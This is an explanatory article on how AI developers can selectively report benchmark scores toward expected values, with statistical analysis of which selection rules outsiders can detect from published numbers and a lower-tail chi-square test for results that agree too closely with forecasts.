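# Detecting selective reporting of AI evaluation results toward developers' expected values

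## How an evaluation result is produced and how it can be selected

AI developers test their models before and after release and publish some of the results. Customers, regulators and rival companies see the published numbers but little of the work behind them. A developer that runs a test several times, or in several ways, has to decide which result to publish. *Selective reporting* is publishing a result, or a version of it, with a probability that depends on the result itself. It often favours results close to a number that the developer had already claimed, forecast, aimed at or needed. That number is the *expected value* (not the mathematical mean, which statisticians call by the same name).

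A developer can select results in this way without being dishonest, and results that weren't selected can by chance look as if they were. A developer can also select in ways that can't be detected from the published numbers.

### Basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, used to compare models. The *score* is usually the share of items a model gets right. The *prompt* is the question and any accompanying instructions the model receives. For tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program, the model runs inside a *scaffold*, which is software that gives it tools and calls it repeatedly until the task ends.

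A *capability evaluation* measures how well a model can do something. A *safety evaluation* tests whether a model could be dangerous, for instance by helping someone make a weapon, so a low score is often the desired result. Developers describe both kinds in a *system card*, a document published with a model that covers its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. System cards, announcements, papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models) make up the *published record*, which is everything outsiders can read and therefore excludes internal logs.

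### From raw runs to a published number

Suppose a developer wants to publish its new model's score on a 200-question benchmark. It has to make at least six decisions before it can do so.

**Which version of the model.** Training produces a series of saved copies, called checkpoints, and sometimes several parallel models that differ only in their random starting point or the order of their training data. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats the score differences among these models as noise and describes ways to measure it. The same noise gives a developer a range of scores to choose from when reporting results. Companies can also test variants privately and publish only the best-scoring one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based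 on people's preferences between models' answers.

**Prompt, settings and scaffold.** Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public code libraries for running GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions. All four set up the test differently, and their default temperatures (how randomly the model chooses words) ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then varied the prompt and temperature for one OpenAI model and got averages between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, it could not tell those differences from chance, and repeating a single set-up gave a similar spread. So a developer who tries a few reasonable settings may be able to choose among scores up to six percentage points apart. Scaffolds matter more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold made a difference of up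 to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

A developer can have the model answer each question once or many times. With many attempts, the developer can average the scores, take the majority answer, or count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds (pass@k, where k is the number of attempts). These are different measures. A model with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on each independent attempt has an average score of 50%, but its pass@4 is about 94%.

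A score can depend on how the answers are marked. On a multiple-choice test, software usually searches the model's text for a letter, and a strict search misses correct answers in an unusual format. On open questions, a second model often marks the answers, and the choice of that model can change the score. Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs that crash. In an experiment on companies that host models, Epoch AI counted persistent errors as wrong answers, but for its public results it resolves such errors first, except in pathological cases. Either rule is defensible if the developer sets it in advance.

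**Which items to leave out.** OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. That is an ordinary reason, but omitting 23 problems can still change the score. A model that scores 70% on the 477 could score anywhere from about 67% to 71% on the full set.

A developer can choose whether to publish a result and which number to put first. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. It had prompted the model to reason step by step, and it compared the result with rivals' scores obtained without such prompting. Chan pointed out that July, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the rivals' conditions. Both figures were true, and OpenAI's caption disclosed the method. The announcement also included six of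 the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 Opus. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, but the published record alone can't settle that.

Three checkpoints, four prompts, two marking rules and two ways of treating crashed runs give 48 possible scores for what would usually be called one model on one benchmark. Social scientists call selecting among such results p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a researcher who tries reasonable analyses in turn until one gives a statistically significant finding, then reports only that one. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024), Leech and colleagues classify many equivalent practices in AI, all short of outright fraud. Many involve making the choices listed above after seeing the scores, such as picking the benchmark, subset of questions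 or test software that makes a model look better, or giving a rival's model weaker settings than one's own.

### How far a score moves by chance

Selection needs something to select from, and chance supplies part of it even when nobody changes a setting. *Sampling error* is the variation in a score that comes from the questions drawn and from the model's random outputs. The *standard error* is its estimated size, expressed as a standard deviation. For a proportion p of right answers on n independent questions, with one attempt at each, the formula is

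SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or about 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 64% to 76%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that these standard error bars suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but are inadequate below a few hundred, so they may be unreliable for a 200-question test. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, checked this on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage. The simple standard error was 0.44 points, and accounting for shared passages raised it to 1.34, about three times as large.

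The 3.2 points also mix two kinds of error. One comes from the choice of questions: another 200, equally fair, might have been easier or harder for this model. The other comes from repeated runs: the same model can answer the same question differently on Tuesday. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. Their variances add up, and if the model answers each question K times and the developer averages the results, only the part from repeated runs shrinks:

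SE² = ( V_questions + V_runs / K ) / n

V_questions is the variance across questions of the model's probability of answering correctly. V_runs is the variance of the score across repeated runs of a single question, averaged over all questions.

Two extreme cases show how the sampling error in a 70% score can come from different sources. One model always solves 140 of the 200 questions and always fails the other 60, so every run gives exactly 70% and all the sampling error comes from the choice of questions. Another model has a 70% chance on each question, so all the sampling error comes from variation between runs. Real models fall in between. Wang found that the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution describes well how a model's chance of success varies across questions, and under that distribution the two sources contribute equal variance. In the 200-question example, each source then contributes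 an error of about 2.3 points (they combine as squares, so 2.3 and 2.3 make 3.2). Averaging eight attempts per question would reduce the total to about 2.4, and no number of attempts would bring it below 2.3.

The split determines how much honest results should vary. Single runs of one model on the same 200 questions should scatter by about 2.3 points, and averages of eight attempts by only about 0.8. Someone who expected 3.2 would find honest results suspiciously close together. The 3.2 figure applies to the difference between a score and the model's accuracy on the whole population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark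 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### Where an expected value comes from

To tell whether results lean towards an expected value, an outsider has to know what value the developer expected. There are five usual sources for that value.

- **A public claim.** Once a developer has announced 72%, a later figure of 68% needs an explanation and a figure of 72% doesn't.
- **A forecast from smaller models.** Performance tends to rise in a regular way with a model's size, a pattern known as a scaling law, so a developer can extrapolate to a model it has not finished. Wang suggests the effect of added size as a reference for how large a gain to expect on a given evaluation.
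- **The previous model's score.** People expect a successor to beat it.
- **A rival's score.** Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus with 86.8% on MMLU against 86.4% for GPT-4. By Chan's count MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so that gap is only about one standard error of the difference, if one treats the two scores as separate samples. The GPT-4 figure also dated from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released stronger versions. Chan did not think it unreasonable for Anthropic to use it, but a developer clearly has some say in which rival number it has to beat.
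- **A risk threshold.** Developers' safety policies may name a level of dangerous capability at which they must add safeguards or delay a release. The convenient side is normally below the line.

A result can miss a claim or forecast in either direction. When the expected value is a threshold or the score of a rival or predecessor, what matters is whether the result falls above or below it. Commercial and regulatory motives affect how much a developer cares about either kind of expected value. Outsiders can check for selective reporting toward an expected value only if it was on record before the result, because with enough claims, targets and rivals to pick from afterwards, some number will be close to almost any score.

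### Three forms of selection

Say the developer in the example had announced 72%, and five runs on the 200 questions score 67.5%, 69%, 70%, 71.5% and 73.5%. The average is 70.3%.

*Reporting the highest result* means publishing 73.5%. This raises the published score regardless of what the developer had announced, and the increase grows with the number of runs. In a safety evaluation where a low score is desirable, the equivalent is reporting the lowest result.

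*Reporting the result nearest the expected value* means publishing 71.5%. That is above the average here, but if the announced value had been 69%, the same practice would have lowered the published figure. A developer might do this to look reliable, or because the result closest to the forecast seems the most believable of the five. If the practice leaves a statistical trace, it is a set of results that agree with expectations more closely than their sampling error allows.

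*Checking surprising results harder than welcome ones* can happen with a single run and no unreported results. The first run gives 67.5%, which looks wrong, so the engineers search for a fault. They find that the marking software rejected four right answers because of their format, and they correctly raise the score to 69.5%. But if the first run had given 71.5%, nobody would have searched, and any wrong answers that the software had marked right would have stayed in the score. Each correction makes its own score more accurate, but the scores as a group drift towards what people expected.

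This last habit is mostly good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to begin with small runs and confirm that the results fall broadly in the expected range. It also advises them to compare early results with the developer's reported scores and investigate substantial discrepancies, since a badly configured copy of a model can score far too low. The Network recommends making that comparison on a small exploratory set, separate from the questions behind the final result. This limits bias in the final result, though the suggested set of two to five items will expose only gross faults. Epoch AI describes evaluators experimenting at length with outside hosts' copies of a model to replicate known scores. If an evaluator keeps looking for faults until the numbers match,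 and then stops, the run is independent in the sense that someone other than the developer carried it out, but it is weaker evidence about the developer's number than it appears.

In all three cases, the reported score comes from a real test and the developer could show the log, so none of them is fabrication, which means reporting a score that no run produced. But the reader doesn't see the other logs, or doesn't know that a less welcome result would have been checked more closely. Chan thinks outright fraud is rare in this field.

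Training on the test questions, or *contamination*, changes the model, while selection changes which of the model's results the public sees. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes to contamination: benchmark files collected with the rest of the web, blog posts that discuss the questions, practice material written in the style of the test, and deliberate inclusion to raise a leaderboard score. An outsider who reruns a contaminated model on the same questions will get the same inflated score, whereas if the developer reported only its luckiest run, a rerun should on average score lower. Inflation from contamination shows only on new material. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes DeepSeek models and GPT-4o, whose scores dropped sharply on programming problems published after the models' release or training cutoff dates.

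The distinction is less clear when a developer tries many prompts on the test questions and keeps the best. Part of the gain comes from luck and will disappear on a rerun. Part may come from a prompt that happens to suit those 200 questions, and this gain will survive a rerun with the same prompt but disappear on new questions, much as a gain from contamination does. Part may also come from a prompt that is better in general. The Network recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting on another, and it counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in eliciting a model's capabilities.

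## When published numbers alone can reveal selection

An outsider may have only the published record, such as a few hundred scores, each with a standard error and a number to compare it with. Economists and medical statisticians know this problem well, because journals publish test results but rarely report how many others the researchers computed. Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, works out which kinds of selection anyone could detect in such a collection, whatever test they used. His data come from economics and medicine, but the argument requires only results with a known sampling error, so it also applies to AI scores that meet that condition.

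### What honest results must look like

The outsider begins by standardising each result, which means dividing a difference by its standard error. If a model scores 75.2% where the developer had forecast 72%, and the standard error is 3.2 points, the standardised result is 1. Faridani's honest model is

T = H + Z

T is the standardised result. H is the true effect, the difference that would remain if there were no sampling error, also measured in standard errors. Z is the sampling error, which follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and is independent of H. The true effect can differ from one result to the next, and its distribution, Π, can have any shape. The outsider doesn't know Π. The density of honest results is then

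f(t) = ∫ φ(t − h) dΠ(h)

where φ is the standard normal density. To draw this curve, put a bell curve of standard width on every true effect and add them up, giving the commoner effects more weight.

A collection of results passes as honest if some Π could have produced it without selection. Selection is undetectable, in Faridani's sense, if it turns the distribution of results into one that another Π could have produced without selection. Passing therefore shows only that the results could have been reported honestly.

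For every Π, the curve has no jumps, because a weighted sum of smooth bell curves is also smooth. There must therefore be about as many honest results just above 1.96 as just below it. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, add that the same model rules out tall spikes for every Π, because a weighted average of bell curves can't be taller than a single one. At most about 20% of honest results are therefore expected to fall within a quarter of a standard error of any given value.

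The other property is a minimum variance. H and Z are independent, so their variances add:

Var(T) = Var(H) + Var(Z) = Var(H) + 1 ≥ 1

Even if a developer's forecasts were all exactly right, its scores would scatter around them with a variance of 1 when the differences are measured in standard errors. A variance below 1 is called underdispersion, and a lower-tail chi-square test can check whether the shortfall is larger than chance would explain.

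The minimum applies when the standard errors are correct and the sampling errors are independent. For example, if repeated runs on the same 200 questions are standardised by 3.2 points when the correct standard error is 2.3, honest results will have a variance of about 0.5.

### Selection that leaves a trace

Suppose a developer wants to announce a statistically significant lead over a rival, defined as a standardised result above 1.96. It runs the evaluation once and publishes the result if it exceeds 1.96. Otherwise, it runs the evaluation again and publishes the better of the two results. A first result of 1.97 is always published, but a first result of 1.95 is published only if the second is lower. Some results just under the threshold therefore go unpublished, while all those just over it are published, so the density of published results jumps at 1.96. Faridani shows that this happens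 whatever the true effects are, because the density would have no jump without selective reporting.

The jump can still be tiny. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, derive the distribution of results under this rule. For a fixed true effect and independent errors, their formula gives a density just above the threshold that is (1 + F)/(2F) times the density just below it, where F is the chance that a single run misses. If the model has no real lead, F is 0.975 and the jump is about 1%. If the real lead is two standard errors, F is 0.48 and the density rises by about half. They also find that the expected hump on the favourable side of a threshold appears only in special cases, so an outsider who finds no hump cannot conclude that this rule was not used.

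Withholding results below a cut-off also leaves a jump in the density of published results. Andrews and Kasy show that the size of the jump equals the ratio of the publication probabilities just above and just below the cut-off. If a developer published every statistically significant lead and one in ten of the others, the density of published z-statistics would jump tenfold at 1.96.

Faridani doesn't discuss publishing whichever result lies nearest an expected value, but one can work out the trace from his model. Standardise each result against the expected value, so that an exact match is 0. The developer runs the evaluation twice, with independent errors, and publishes the result closer to 0. For a true gap h between the model's accuracy and the expected value, the density of the published result is

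2 φ(t − h) × P(|T₂| > |t|)

where T₂ is the result that the developer leaves out. The second factor is largest at t = 0 and falls away on both sides at a constant initial slope, so the curve comes to a sharp point at the expected value. An honest curve has no sharp points. Varying the true gap doesn't smooth it away, since every gap contributes a point in the same place.

If the true gap is always zero, this rule also cuts the variance to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. If the gaps vary a lot, the variance can be well above 1, which leaves only the sharp point as a sign of selection, and seeing it takes a very large record. The outsider must also have the right expected value. If a developer was aiming at private targets and the outsider standardises against its public forecasts, the points fall in different places for different results and blur together.

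### Selection that leaves none

Now suppose the developer always runs the evaluation twice and publishes the higher result, with no threshold involved. Let the true effects follow a standard normal distribution. Write Z₁ for the true effect and Z₂ and Z₃ for the two sampling errors, all independent. The published result is

T = Z₁ + max(Z₂, Z₃)

For the selective developer, Z₁ is the true effect and max(Z₂, Z₃) is the noise. An honest developer that runs each evaluation once could publish results with exactly the same distribution, Z₁ + max(Z₂, Z₃), if its sampling error were Z₁ and its true effects were distributed like max(Z₂, Z₃). No test on the published numbers can tell the two developers apart, however many results they publish, even though the average true effect is 0 for the selective developer and 0.56 for the honest one.

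Faridani extends this to the best of k results that share one true effect, where the errors of any two results have correlation ρ. He assumes the true effect is H = A + S, where A and S are independent, A can have any distribution, and S is normal with variance s².

1. Write each error as √ρ Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) Wᵢ, where Z₀ is common to all k results and Wᵢ belongs to one of them.
2. The largest Wᵢ equals the average of all the Wᵢ plus an excess D. For normal variables, the average and D are independent.
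3. Collect the normal parts of the published result: S, the common error and the average error. Their variances add up to s² + ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.
4. If this total is at least 1, one can split off a standard normal piece, call it sampling error, and call everything else (including D) the true effect. That gives the record an honest explanation.

Rearranging the condition in the last step gives

s² ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

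For 27 results with independent errors, k = 27 and ρ = 0, so s² must be at least 26/27, or about 0.96. This means the normal part of the true effects needs a standard deviation of at least about 0.98 standard errors. Picking the best of 27 raises the published result by about two standard errors on average. On a 200-question benchmark with a standard error of 3.2 points, a spread of about 3.2 points in the true effects would hide an average exaggeration of roughly 6.5 points.

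The right-hand side is below 1 for any k, so a spread of one standard error is enough to hide selection of the best result from any number of tries. Correlated errors make selection easier to hide. If half the error variance comes from questions that all 27 runs share, ρ is 0.5 and s² only needs to be 0.48, but the average exaggeration also shrinks to about 4.6 points.

Choosing the best result can be detectable when the true effects don't vary enough. Faridani simulates taking the best of eight results when the true effect is always zero. The curve looks smooth, but its variance is 0.37, which is too low to occur without selection. When he gives the true effects a normal distribution with variance 1, this sign of selection disappears. Elliott and colleagues also find that choosing the best result leaves no jump, and that in one of their examples the remaining violation is barely visible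 on a graph.

A developer can also publish an honest score with the smallest of several standard errors. Let L be the true standard error divided by the published one, so L is at least 1. The published standardised result is then L(H + Z). The stretched error LZ has variance L², the same as the sum of an ordinary sampling error and an independent normal variable with variance L² − 1. An outsider will mistake the added variable for extra variation in the true effects. So for two-sided tests, which count a difference in either direction, an outsider cannot detect this choice for any Π, if the sampling error is independent of the choice of standard error. In Faridani's example, there are no true effects and the published standard error is half the correct size. About 33% of results then look significant instead of 5%, and the published results match those of an honest literature whose true effects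 have a variance of 3.

The choice of standard error matters for benchmarks with grouped questions, such as DROP, where the correct standard error is about three times the simple one. If a developer always used the simple one on such a benchmark, about half of the differences due purely to chance would look significant, and readers would mistake the inflated spread of test statistics for real differences.

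In one-sided tests, however, the preferred standard error depends on the sign of the result. A developer that wants to show improvement prefers a small standard error for a gain and a large one for a loss. Elliott and colleagues show that this produces a jump where the difference is zero, although the jump is often very small.

The last of Faridani's invisible rules looks like good judgement. Suppose a developer publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance, given that result, that the true effect is at least c. By Bayes' rule, the density of published results is proportional to

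f(t) × P(H ≥ c | T = t)

which is the joint density of getting the result t and having a true effect of at least c. So the published results have exactly the distribution they would have if the developer had studied only effects above c and published everything. This works for any Π. In Faridani's example the true effects are standard normal and c is 0. The record looks as though every true effect were positive, but a third of the published results have negative true effects behind them.

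For this to work exactly, the developer must know the distribution of its own true effects and publish at random with the stated probability. If it instead published everything above a fixed level of confidence, there would be a jump at that level. Presumably few developers follow the rule exactly. But the rule is worrying because it is so reasonable, and a team that gradually becomes more willing to publish results the more likely they look to be real is doing something close to it.

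### Small shares and unlimited harm

Even selection rules that leave a trace in the published numbers are hard to detect when few people use them. Selective reporting distorts the overall curve in proportion to τ, the share of published results that comes from selective reporters. Chance also distorts the curve, by an amount of order 1/√n, where n is the number of published results. This is 5% for 400 results and 1% for 10,000.

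Outsiders could still detect selection near that level if they knew the distribution of true effects, but they don't, and a slightly different distribution also changes the curve. Faridani shows that when the true effects can take any value in some interval, a small reweighting of them can imitate any small distortion as closely as one likes, to a first approximation. A valid test must keep its false-alarm rate at, say, 5% for all those honest alternatives. So when τ is of order 1/√n, the difference between the selective record and its closest honest imitation is too small to distinguish from chance, and the test flags the selective record no more often than an honest one.

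The result covers every test based on the distribution of standardised results. It also applies to threshold retries, even though they always leave a jump. It describes what happens as n grows and gives only an order of magnitude, so 5% is not an exact cut-off for 400 results. A larger share may still escape detection if the selection rule is invisible. If the rule leaves a trace and the share stays fixed as the record grows, Faridani's projection test, which measures how far the results lie from the nearest honest distribution, will eventually detect the selection.

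The distribution can't put an upper limit on the harm either. Under the rule based on the probability of a large true effect, the published record looks like an honest one in which every effect exceeds c. Faridani shows that if true effects have no upper bound, raising c can push the median effect implied by the record arbitrarily far above the real median without leaving a trace. He notes that work by Kudrin gives a lower limit on the share of results that selective reporters contributed, and that Copas and Jackson showed how to bound the bias if the fraction of results that were published is known. A count of the evaluations a developer ran would therefore be useful even without the scores.

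### What replications and standard errors add

Andrews and Kasy ask what additional information would let an outsider work out p(x), the probability of publishing a result x, and they give two sets of conditions.

Under one set, the outsider has replications. Someone repeats each published study by the same protocol on a new sample from the same population, and reports the outcome whatever it is. Before selection, an original result of 2.5 followed by a replication of 1 is exactly as likely as 1 followed by 2.5. Selection affects only the original. If the first pattern turns up ten times as often as the second among published studies, a result of 2.5 was ten times as likely to be published as a result of 1. In general,

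(frequency of b then a) / (frequency of a then b) = p(b) / p(a)

This yields ratios of publication probabilities but not their absolute levels. Halving every probability would leave the published distribution unchanged, so the outsider can't learn how many results are missing. Andrews and Kasy applied the method to replications in experimental economics and psychology and estimated that significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. The condition fails if people publish replications only when they contradict the original.

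Replications also distinguish the pairs of records that looked identical above. When a developer publishes the higher of two runs and the true effects average 0, its published results average 0.56 but fresh runs average 0. For an honest developer with the same published record, fresh runs also average 0.56. Under the rule based on the probability of a positive effect, published results average 0.80 and fresh runs average 0.40, whereas an honest developer's fresh runs would average 0.80.

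The other set of conditions needs no new experiments. It requires true effects, measured in their original units, to be independent of standard errors, and publication to depend only on the standardised result. Without selection, imprecise studies should then give the same distribution of estimates as precise ones, with more noise. If small estimates are missing among the imprecise studies, where they would be insignificant, selection explains the gaps, and their pattern identifies p(x) up to scale. The journal version of the paper, *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019), reports that the two approaches gave similar results where data were available for both.

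Faridani constructs a case that seems to meet this second set of conditions, yet the selection still escapes detection. The true difference b is independent of the standard error σ. The developer publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance that b is at least c, given the result and σ. For every value of σ, the share of results published therefore equals the share of true differences that are at least c. The published standard errors keep their original distribution, and the differences implied by the published results are still independent of them, so comparing precise results with imprecise ones does not reveal the selection.

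This is consistent with Andrews and Kasy. Their condition is that publication depends only on the standardised result, and here it also depends on σ. They can allow for a separate preference for precise studies, but in Faridani's rule the effects of the standardised result and σ can't be separated. An outsider can't confirm from the published numbers that the condition holds, and a developer that takes sample size into account, as it should, when judging a result violates it.

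### From test statistics to AI scores

An outsider can apply any of this to an AI score only if the published record contains enough to compute T. To compare the score with an expected value, the outsider needs both values, the number of questions actually scored, the number of attempts at each question and any grouping of questions. If the expected value is a forecast with its own uncertainty, the outsider also needs its standard error.

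To assess a comparison between two models on the same questions, the outsider also needs to know how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose both models score around 70% on 200 questions and one leads by 6 points. If their errors are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points and T is 1.3. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error is 3.2 points and T is 1.9. Publishing each model's answers question by question would let the outsider calculate the correlation.

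Rounding can make the calculation unreliable. A score of 70% on 16,000 independent questions has a standard error of about 0.36 points, so rounding it to a whole percentage leaves T uncertain over a range of 2.8. Faridani drops results whose range exceeds 0.5. On small benchmarks, the possible scores are widely spaced. With 200 questions, they move in steps of half a point, and the normal distribution only approximates them. An outsider who ignored either problem could mistake an arithmetic artifact for evidence of selection.

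Even when T is known, the true effects in AI results vary in the way that hides selection. Suppose an announcement compares a model with a rival on 20 benchmarks, and the model's real lead is 3 points on each. With uncorrelated errors, H is about 0.7 on a 200-question benchmark and about 6 on one with 16,000 questions. The true effects therefore vary widely even though the lead in points is constant, and in practice the lead also varies across benchmarks and models. No finite set of benchmarks has exactly the normal component that Faridani's proof requires, but 20 results are far too few to detect the difference.

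The second of Andrews and Kasy's approaches also works poorly for AI scores. A model near 98% on 200 questions has a standard error of 1 point, compared with 3.2 points at 70%, and it also has much less room to lead a rival. Small gaps and small standard errors therefore occur together even without selection. Replications look more promising, since a model is far easier to test again than a sample of people. A rerun on the same questions can reveal that a score came from a lucky run, but it repeats any error from the choice of questions.

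Published numbers reveal the most when the true effect barely changes, for example when a developer has reported the same model on the same benchmark many times under the same settings. Var(H) is then close to zero, and the minimum variance becomes a demanding check, provided the standard error is for repeated runs. If the results fail this check, the cause could be selection or wrong standard errors. The numbers also don't show at what stage selection took place because, as Elliott and colleagues point out, one generally can't distinguish choosing among analyses from choosing which finished results to publish.

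| Selection rule | Trace in the published results | Detectable from those results alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Retry only after missing a threshold | Jump at the threshold | Yes, for any true effects, given enough results |
| Withhold some results below a cut-off | Jump equal to the ratio of publication probabilities | Yes, given enough results |
| Publish the result nearest an expected value | Sharp point at that value; variance below 1 if true gaps are all zero | Yes, given enough results and the right expected value |
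| Publish the best of k results | Variance can fall below 1 if true effects hardly vary | No, if s² ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k) |
| Choose the smallest standard error, two-sided test | None | No, for any true effects |
| Choose the most favourable standard error, one-sided test | Jump at zero, often very small | Yes, given enough results |
| Publish with the probability that the true effect is large | None, even alongside correct standard errors | No, for any true effects |
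| Any of these rules, in a share of results of order 1/√n | Too faint to separate from chance | No, when true effects vary over an interval |

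## Testing whether results lie too close to an expected value

Suppose a developer forecasts its scores on ten benchmarks, runs the evaluations, and finds that every score is within one standard error of its forecast. This agreement is a little too close, because even with perfect forecasts, about a third of the scores should fall further away than that. Honest results have a minimum variance, so outsiders can test whether reported scores agree too closely with the forecasts.

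### The lower-tail chi-square test

Let each result be x, its standard error s and its expected value e. Standardise each result, square it and add up the squares:

Q = Σ ((xᵢ − eᵢ) / sᵢ)²

If every expected value is exactly right and the developer reports honestly, each term is the square of a standard normal variable. Q then follows the chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of results, so its average is n.

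Wrong expected values can only make Q larger. To see why, take one result and ask how often it falls within some distance c of its expected value. The answer is the area under a bell curve across a window of width 2c. That area is largest when the window sits at the centre of the curve, which happens when the expected value is right. An error in either direction moves the window towards a thinner part of the curve. Adding up independent terms preserves the inequality, so for any number q,

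P(Q ≤ q) ≤ P(χ²ₙ ≤ q)

The p-value is the chance that a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom is no larger than the observed Q. Unlike the usual goodness-of-fit test, this one rejects when Q is too small rather than too large. The outsider doesn't have to know how good the developer's forecasts were.

Suppose the ten standardised results are 0.3, −0.5, 0.1, 0.8, −0.2, −0.9, 0.4, 0.6, −0.7 and 1.0. Their squares add up to 3.85, whereas the sum would average 10 for honest results with perfect forecasts. The p-value is 0.046.

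The inequality holds only if the standard errors are correct, the sampling errors are independent and the developer fixed the expected values beforehand. The true gaps don't have to be independent. If a model turns out stronger than forecast on every benchmark, that only makes Q larger. But if a developer adjusts its forecast after a pilot run on the same questions, x and e share sampling error, so their agreement proves very little.

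A single result is almost useless for this test. A model with a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly will score exactly 70% about 6% of the time, so even a perfect match with an expected score of 70% is not significant at the usual 5% level.

### Publishing the nearer of two runs

Suppose a developer runs every evaluation twice and publishes whichever score is nearer the expected value. Suppose also that the expected value is correct and the errors are independent. If the standardised results of the two runs are Z₁ and Z₂, the square of the published result is the smaller of Z₁² and Z₂².

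The two squares add up to 2 on average. Their difference factorises:

Z₁² − Z₂² = (Z₁ − Z₂)(Z₁ + Z₂)

The two factors are independent normal variables with variance 2, and each has an average absolute size of 2/√π. The squares therefore differ by 4/π on average, and the smaller one averages

(2 − 4/π) / 2 = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36

With ten such results, Q averages 3.6, giving a p-value of about 0.04. With twenty, it averages 7.3, giving a p-value of about 0.004. Individual records vary around these figures, so at the 5% level the test would flag this developer roughly 60% of the time with ten results and 90% of the time with twenty.

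All of this depends on the expected value being nearly right. Suppose the developer has announced a score well above what the model can do. Both runs will usually fall short of the announcement, and the nearer one is then simply the higher one. More exactly, the higher run is the nearer whenever the midpoint of the two lies below the expected value. If the expected value is h standard errors above the truth, this happens with probability Φ(h√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average square of the published result becomes

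1 + h² − (2/π) e^(−h²) − (2h/√π) erf(h)

where e is here the base of natural logarithms and erf is the error function. An honest single run gives 1 + h².

| Expected value above the truth, in standard errors | How often the nearer run is the higher one | Average square, honest single run | Average square, nearer of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 92% | 2.00 | 0.81 |
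| 2 | 99.8% | 5.00 | 2.74 |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 10.00 | 6.61 |

The average square exceeds 1 once the expected value is more than about 1.2 standard errors from the true score. On a 200-question benchmark with a standard error of 3.2 points, that distance is less than 4 points. Even at one standard error, a typical Q for ten results gives a p-value of about 0.4. The test can therefore detect developers that forecast accurately and then select results close to the forecast, but it mostly misses developers that announce ambitious scores and rerun the evaluation until they get close.

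One very bad forecast can also mask nine suspiciously good ones, because a miss of five standard errors adds 25 to Q. A cruder test, which counts the results that fall within half a standard error of their expected values, is less affected because a bad forecast lowers the count by at most one. An honestly reported result has at most a 38% chance of falling that close, however good the forecast. If a developer reports the nearer of two runs, the chance is 62% when the forecast is right. The outsider can compare the count with a binomial distribution, but must fix the width of the window in advance to avoid choosing one that favours a particular conclusion.

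### Stopping the search for errors

Checking surprising results harder than welcome ones can also bring scores too close to a forecast, even with one run per evaluation.

Suppose the standard error is again 3.2 points, the forecast is correct, and half of all evaluations contain a fault in the marking or set-up that is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 6.4 points. The engineers accept any score within 3.2 points of the forecast. If a score is further away, they search for a fault, and they always find and remove it if there is one.

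If chance lowers a run's score by 6 points and a fault raises it by 6.4, the score is 0.4 points above the forecast and nobody looks for the fault. With ordinary luck, the same fault would have pushed the score outside the accepted range, and the engineers would have fixed it. The faults that remain are therefore mostly ones that cancel bad luck. In this example, the variance of the standardised results falls to 0.84, compared with 1 if every fault had been removed and 3 if none had.

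An outsider would need about 200 results for an even chance of detecting a variance of 0.84. The habit can do harm with far fewer results than that. If the model's real accuracy is one standard error below the forecast, the same rule raises the average published score by about 0.7 points, even though every correction the engineers made was right.

Physics has some well-documented cases of results lying too close to an expected value. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, describes the first measurement of the pressure of light, by Nichols and Hull, which agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Bell and Green later found that they had used a wrong constant, taken some logarithms to the wrong base and made mistakes with units. With those errors corrected, the measurement differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked their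 arithmetic more carefully if the mistakes had moved the result away from the theory.

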